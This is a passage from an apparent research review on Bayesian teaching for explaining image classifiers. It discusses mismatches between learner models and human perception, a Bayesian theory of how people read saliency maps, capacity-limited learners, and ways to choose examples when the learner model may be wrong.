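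| Calculation | People weigh all the examples by Bayes' rule, or fit a formula to them | No |
| Awareness of being taught | People treat the examples as ordinary evidence | No |

### A learner built from the target model

In the ImageNet study, the learner model and the target model shared all their parameters, so any photograph had the same features for both. The target model labelled the barn "Flagpole" because the photograph's features were closer to those of the flagpoles than to those of the barns. Given typical examples of both categories, the learner model would tend to make the same mistake without any careful teaching, whereas a person looking at the same five photographs sees a barn.

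Yang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as a plausible stand-in for human perception because it learned from labels that people supplied and predicts those labels accurately. But this argument is strongest for photographs that the network labels as people do. Two thirds of the trials used photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, and selecting for errors also selects for photographs on which the network matches human perception less well. The learner model was therefore probably least like a person on the trials where people most needed an explanation.

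Yang and colleagues' own check supports the same conclusion. Among people who saw no examples, fidelity rose with the classifier's accuracy on a category when the classifier was right (β = 1.74), but not when it was wrong (interaction β = −2.57). The researchers describe the calibration as poor when the classifier mislabels a photograph as a category it usually recognises well.

The adversarial study had the same problem more severely, because it used photographs that people recognise easily and the network does not. The gap was probably smaller in the pneumothorax study. Its learner model also used the target model's pixel probabilities, but doctors could see those probabilities in the heat maps, so they had some of the learner model's information.

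### What a different perception does to a score

The one-feature PLDA example can illustrate how a mismatch works, but not how large it is in practice, because the numbers are invented. The set with category B examples at −3 and −2 scored 0.91 for a target image at 0.5 that the classifier had labelled A.

Suppose a person perceives the target image at −0.5 and everything else as the learner model does. The estimated centres of A and B are still 1.33 and −2.22, but the image now lies just on B's side of the midpoint between them. The density of A's cloud at the image falls from 0.261 to 0.104, and B's rises from 0.026 to 0.119. The person therefore gives A a probability of 0.104/(0.104 + 0.119), or about 0.47, so a set that the teacher rated as excellent leaves them undecided.

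People also start with beliefs about the classifier. In the barn study, participants without explanations predicted the classifier's wrong answers only about 33% of the time. Someone who starts by giving A a probability of 0.33 would end up at 0.83 instead of 0.91 if they perceived the image as the learner model does, and at 0.30 instead of 0.47 if they perceived it at −0.5. The table repeats the calculation for the other two sets from the earlier example.

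| Category B examples | Learner model | Different starting belief | Different perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and −2 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| −2 and −1 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The different starting belief lowers every figure but does not change the order of the sets. Under Bayes' rule, a starting belief multiplies the odds by the same amount whichever set the person sees, so a teacher who ignores it will still pick the best set. The different perception matters more because it changes the order. The learner model rates the second set far above the third, but for this person the second set is slightly worse.

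### Does this explain the failure on errors?

In the barn study, simulated fidelity predicted people's answers when the classifier was right but not when it was wrong. This could depend on how closely the network's features match what people perceive. When the classifier is right, the network probably represents the photograph much as a person perceives it, so a set of examples that misleads the learner model also tends to mislead the person. When the classifier is wrong, the two differ, and simulated fidelity measures how well the examples fit the network's representation of the photograph rather than the person's.

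The other obvious explanations fit less well. A strong belief that the classifier will be right should lower people's fidelity on errors, but as the table shows, better sets of examples should still outperform worse ones. This belief could hide the difference only if people were so certain that no examples could change their minds. On average they weren't that certain, although everyone may have been for some photographs.

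If participants had ignored the examples and named what they saw, the scores would not have predicted their answers even when the classifier was right.

Another possible explanation is a bias in how people learn. In their general paper on validation, Yang and colleagues cite evidence that people learn more from information that supports their beliefs than from information that contradicts them. When the classifier was wrong, a good teaching set contradicted what people saw, so they may have discounted it. However, misleading sets also contradicted what people saw when the classifier was right, and they appear to have done considerable harm.

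Shared features are therefore the most plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. The researchers did not ask participants how similar the photographs looked to the examples, and they did not rescore the sets with a learner model that represented images differently. The adversarial study gives a small reason to doubt the explanation. Its learner model used the network's features too, yet people who saw its examples predicted adversarial errors somewhat better than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have given them some useful information, unless seeing any examples would have made them more suspicious.

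### Starting from what people believe

A wrong starting belief in the learner model does not change how the sets rank for a single image, but it matters when a designer decides whether the best set is good enough. In the illustration, the set that scores 0.91 multiplies the odds of A by about ten. It will persuade a person who gave A at least a 9% chance beforehand, but a person who started at 5% will end up at only 35%. Similarly, a set that meets the studies' threshold of 0.8 will not necessarily make people 80% confident. Someone who starts at 33% needs a set that scores about 0.89 to become that confident.

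People also know more about familiar categories than the PLDA learner can infer from two photographs of each. A person who already knew that the centre of category B is at 0.44 would be about 40% confident in A after seeing any of the three sets, because the sets differ only in their B examples, which add nothing to what that person knows. This is consistent with the finding that examples were more useful for unfamiliar categories.

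In the adversarial study, the learner model was biased towards the classifier's label from the start. Some sets of examples may therefore have passed the threshold even though they were too weak to persuade a person who expected the true label.

In their next study, Yang and colleagues built people's measured starting beliefs into the learner model, but the study used saliency maps instead of sets of examples.

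### A theory of how people read saliency maps

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang et al., 2022) starts from belief projection, the idea that people compare a saliency map with the map they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible label. If the AI's map looks like their own map for "Flagpole", they lean towards that label.

The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

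Here x is the image, e is the saliency map and c is a label. P(c | x) is the probability people give the label before they see the map. The researchers took it from the answers of a separate group who predicted the AI's classifications without any explanation.

The likelihood p(e | c, x) is the probability that a person would offer the map e as the reason for the label c. It has the form

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[ −λ (1 − s) ]

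where s is the similarity between the AI's map and the average of the maps that people drew for that label. It equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for maps that don't overlap. The formula follows a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987. The more different two things seem, the less likely people are to extend what they know about one to the other, and this likelihood falls off roughly exponentially. λ determines how quickly it falls, and is the theory's only free parameter.

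For example, suppose a person gives "Barn" a 70% chance and "Flagpole" a 30% chance. The AI's map has a similarity of 0.4 to the map that people draw for "Barn" and 0.7 to the one they draw for "Flagpole". With λ = 5, the map multiplies the odds of "Flagpole" by e^(5 × 0.3), or about 4.5, and the person's belief in "Flagpole" rises from 30% to about 66%. (These numbers are also invented.)

#### The experiment

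The researchers used the 89 photographs from the adversarial study, of which ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. After exclusions, 41 people predicted the AI's label without an explanation, and 46 did so with a saliency map made with the averaging method from the barn study. In a drawing task, 65 people outlined the part of each image that showed the true category. Another 72 outlined the regions they thought a robot would have attended to if it had given the other label. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, but later loosened the rule for excluding people from the drawing task because it would have removed most of them. The original rule led to the same conclusions.

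Without maps, people expected the true label on 73% of trials, and their average fidelity on the AI's errors was about 33%. Maps raised that fidelity by 14 percentage points. The theory predicted a rise of 12 points, although its formula doesn't include whether the AI was right. On correct classifications, maps lowered fidelity by about three points, and the theory predicted a fall of about two.

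Across the 89 images, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. But the theory starts with the answers that other people gave to the same images without maps. Those answers already separate most of the easy cases from the hard ones, so the correlation would probably be fairly high even if the theory were useless for predicting the effect of maps. The correlation also combines images the AI got right with images it got wrong, and people's fidelity differed greatly between the two groups.

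#### Removing one part at a time

The comparisons with simpler versions of the theory are more informative. The researchers predicted people's answers to each image after fitting λ to the other 88. The table shows how much larger the average squared error was for each simpler version than for the full theory.

| Alternative | What it changes | Extra squared error (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
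| Starting beliefs only | Ignores the map | 0.014 (0.004 to 0.024) | 0.006 |
| Pixel differences | Adds up the differences between the maps pixel by pixel | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.010) | 0.02 |
| Beta distribution | Replaces the exponential with a symmetrical curve, so a perfect match counts no more than a complete mismatch | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.025) | 0.003 |

Maps changed fidelity by an average of 8 percentage points per image, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The version that ignores maps can predict none of that change, which implies an average squared error of about 0.035. The full theory's error would then be about 0.021, roughly 40% lower, or a typical error of about 15 percentage points instead of 19. Some of the remaining error must be sampling noise, because each group had fewer than 50 people.

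Comparing the maps improves the theory's predictions, but much of their accuracy comes from the starting beliefs. The theory's similarity measure matters less than its other parts, since replacing it with pixel differences raised the error by only 0.005. The Beta version did about as badly as a version that ignored the map, which is good evidence that people are more persuaded by a map that matches their own.

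The theory addresses the shared-parameter problem by taking both the starting beliefs and the maps for comparison from people instead of from the network. The result on errors is encouraging for this approach, but it doesn't prove that shared features caused the earlier failure, because the new study used maps instead of examples and changed the starting beliefs as well as the perception.

#### What the theory can't yet do

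The theory predicts how people will read a map, but it does not choose examples, and the researchers did not use it to choose maps. Maps made people's predictions worse for 33 of the 89 images, and a designer could use the theory to withhold maps it predicts will mislead people.

At the moment, predicting people's answers this way would take more effort than it saved. To predict the answers of 46 people, the researchers needed 41 others to answer without maps and 137 to draw. Showing the maps to a few dozen people would have been quicker. The drawings become worthwhile if a designer wants to compare many kinds of map on the same images, because they can be reused for each kind. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that software might eventually generate the drawings. They also leave tests on text and tables of data to future work.

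### When people can't use all the evidence

The PLDA learner combines its four examples without error, but participants in the barn study guessed within seconds and may not have looked properly at all the pictures. An experiment on teaching people simple categories varied how well the modelled learner could use its evidence, which the classifier studies did not do.

Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, modelled a learner who classifies a new item by recalling earlier examples. The more similar an example is to the new item, the more it counts. For each category, the model sums the similarities, adds a constant for irrelevant memories, and raises the total to a power γ. It then chooses each category with a probability equal to that category's share of the sum of these results.

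γ represents how much the learner can retrieve before deciding. Suppose the total for one category is 10% higher than for the other. With γ = 4.8, which the researchers estimated from people's answers in an earlier experiment, the learner chooses the better category 61% of the time. With γ = 48, which stands for a learner with almost unlimited capacity, it does so 99% of the time.

The task was to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length. Shorter lines usually belonged to one category and longer lines to the other, but lines of medium length could belong to either. The researchers searched for the 20 training lines that would minimize each learner's expected errors. For the limited learner, the best set had two tight groups of lines, both far from the boundary between the categories. For the high-capacity learner, many sets were equally good, including the same distant groups,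 two groups right next to the boundary, and lines spread out on each side.

The table shows each model's expected error rate. The lowest possible rate was 0.216, because some lines could belong to either category.

| Training set | Limited learner | High-capacity learner |
|---|---|---|
| Groups far from the boundary | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Spread out | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| Groups near the boundary | 0.397 | 0.216 |
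| Random | 0.332 | 0.262 |

Patil and colleagues then taught 600 people with one of these four kinds of set and tested them on 60 lines without feedback. People did best with the distant groups and the spread-out lines, with no significant difference between the two. They did significantly worse with the groups near the boundary than with random lines. Of the participants, 97% could tell which of the two lines nearest the boundary was longer, so poor eyesight does not explain the worse results.

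A teaching set that was optimal for the wrong learner model was therefore worse than no selection. Under that model, the set scored the same as two harmless ones, so a designer would have had no warning that the choice mattered.

The experiment also shows that a learner model can be useful for choosing examples without predicting individuals well. Each person in the random group saw different lines, so the researchers could compare each person's errors with the model's prediction. The correlation was only 0.27 for the limited learner and 0.20 for the high-capacity one. The comparison between chosen and random lines is not entirely fair, because only the random sets included lines with misleading labels.

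Other studies suggest that modeling people's limits helps. In the study of simulated driving, the only approximate learner model that clearly beat the exact Bayesian one assumed that people could not tell similar paths apart. *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner* (2018) uses a model of memory and the learner's earlier answers to choose the next flashcard, for example when teaching German vocabulary. This schedule did better than simpler ones with both people and simulated learners.

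It isn't clear how far these results apply to explaining classifiers. The examples in the barn study stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to remember them, although they still had to compare them quickly. Patil and colleagues' result suggests that the PLDA learner's preference for extreme examples of the rival category may be less harmful than it looks, because exaggerated examples are easier for people to keep apart. But Patil and colleagues tested people on the full range of lines, whereas the barn study's examples had to explain only one photograph.

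### When people know that someone chose the examples

In a footnote, Zhu calls Bayesian learners "oblivious" to the fact that a teacher has designed their examples, but people may be aware of it. Participants in the barn study were told to look closely at the examples to work out what the robot would do, which may well lead someone to assume that the examples are there to help.

In the one-feature example, suppose such a person knows that a teacher picked one of the three sets with probability proportional to the learner model's confidence in the label being taught. Those confidences add up to 2.07 for A and 0.93 for B. Sets that favour A are common in this pool, so seeing one is weaker evidence for A than it appears.

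| Set | Ignoring the teacher | After one round of reasoning about the teacher | After full back-and-forth reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Middle | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Worst | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

A person who reasons fully about the teacher reads the middle set as slight evidence against A, because a teacher who wanted to convey A had a better set available. But the sets rank in the same order in every column. With only two possible labels, reasoning about the teacher multiplies the odds by the same factor for every set, just as a different starting belief does. If the scores in the pool average 0.5, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. So for a two-choice prediction task, ignoring people's awareness of being taught should do little harm to the choice of examples, although it could distort the predicted probabilities.

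This reasoning does not extend to targets with many possible values, such as an agent's whole policy or the range of a category. In the card experiment, people judged the range of a category differently when they thought a teacher had picked the cards. The reasoning also assumes that people know which sets the teacher could have shown, but participants in the classifier studies did not know this.

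Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) analyse the general case in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*. They represent the possible examples and conclusions as a table, and alternately rescale its rows and columns until it stops changing, which corresponds to the teacher and learner reasoning about each other. Bayesian teaching performs only one step of this process. They prove that the final result changes only slightly if the teacher's and learner's assumptions about each other differ slightly, and conclude that methods that stop early are much more sensitive when one misjudges the other.

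This is a reason for caution about the one-step rule, but it doesn't show that full reasoning would work better with people. The proof guarantees that small errors have small effects but doesn't establish how small. The theory also describes a learner who does the full reasoning too, which someone glancing at four photographs probably doesn't do.

### Choosing examples when the learner model may be wrong

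Yang and colleagues use Wang and colleagues' theory to argue for drawing sets at random, in proportion to their teaching probabilities. Wang and colleagues include a parameter that controls how strongly the teacher favours the best example, and they find that very greedy choices are unstable. For example, if two sets have almost the same score, a tiny error in the learner model can reverse their order. A teacher who always shows the top set would then show everyone a different one, whereas the probabilities of a random draw would barely change.

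There are also options in between. In the one-feature example, raising each score to the fifth power before drawing a set changes the three sets' chances from 44%, 35% and 21% to 75%, 23% and 2%. This nearly eliminates the worst set without always choosing the best one.

Even when the learner model is wrong, drawing sets at random can work less well than always showing the top-ranked set. The person who perceives the image at −0.5 ends up 47% confident in A if the teacher always shows the top-ranked set, but only 37% confident on average after a proportional draw. Random draws do better on average only if the top-ranked set is worse for people than the average set drawn.

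The three tied sets in the line experiment illustrate a more modest benefit of drawing a new set for each learner. A teacher who relied on the high-capacity model and picked one of the sets at random would have a one in three chance of giving everyone the harmful one. Drawing separately for each learner gives the same average result but limits the harm to about a third of them. It also produces data on all three sets, so the designer could discover that one is harmful.

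Another approach is to look for a set of examples that works reasonably well for several plausible learners. Yang and colleagues would instead give each group of users its own learner model. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that broadcasting the same lesson to learners who differ in structure is inherently inefficient.

Tailoring examples requires good information about each group of learners. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) compares teachers that choose a demonstration after watching an artificial learner act. When the teachers saw only the learner's first ten actions, a teacher with the right model of how the learner acts did better on average than teachers that ignored the individual. But a teacher that assumed the learner was highly rational did significantly worse than one that showed every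 learner the demonstration with the best average result. A designer who knows little about a group of users may therefore do better with examples that suit most people than with examples tailored to a detailed learner model based on a guess.
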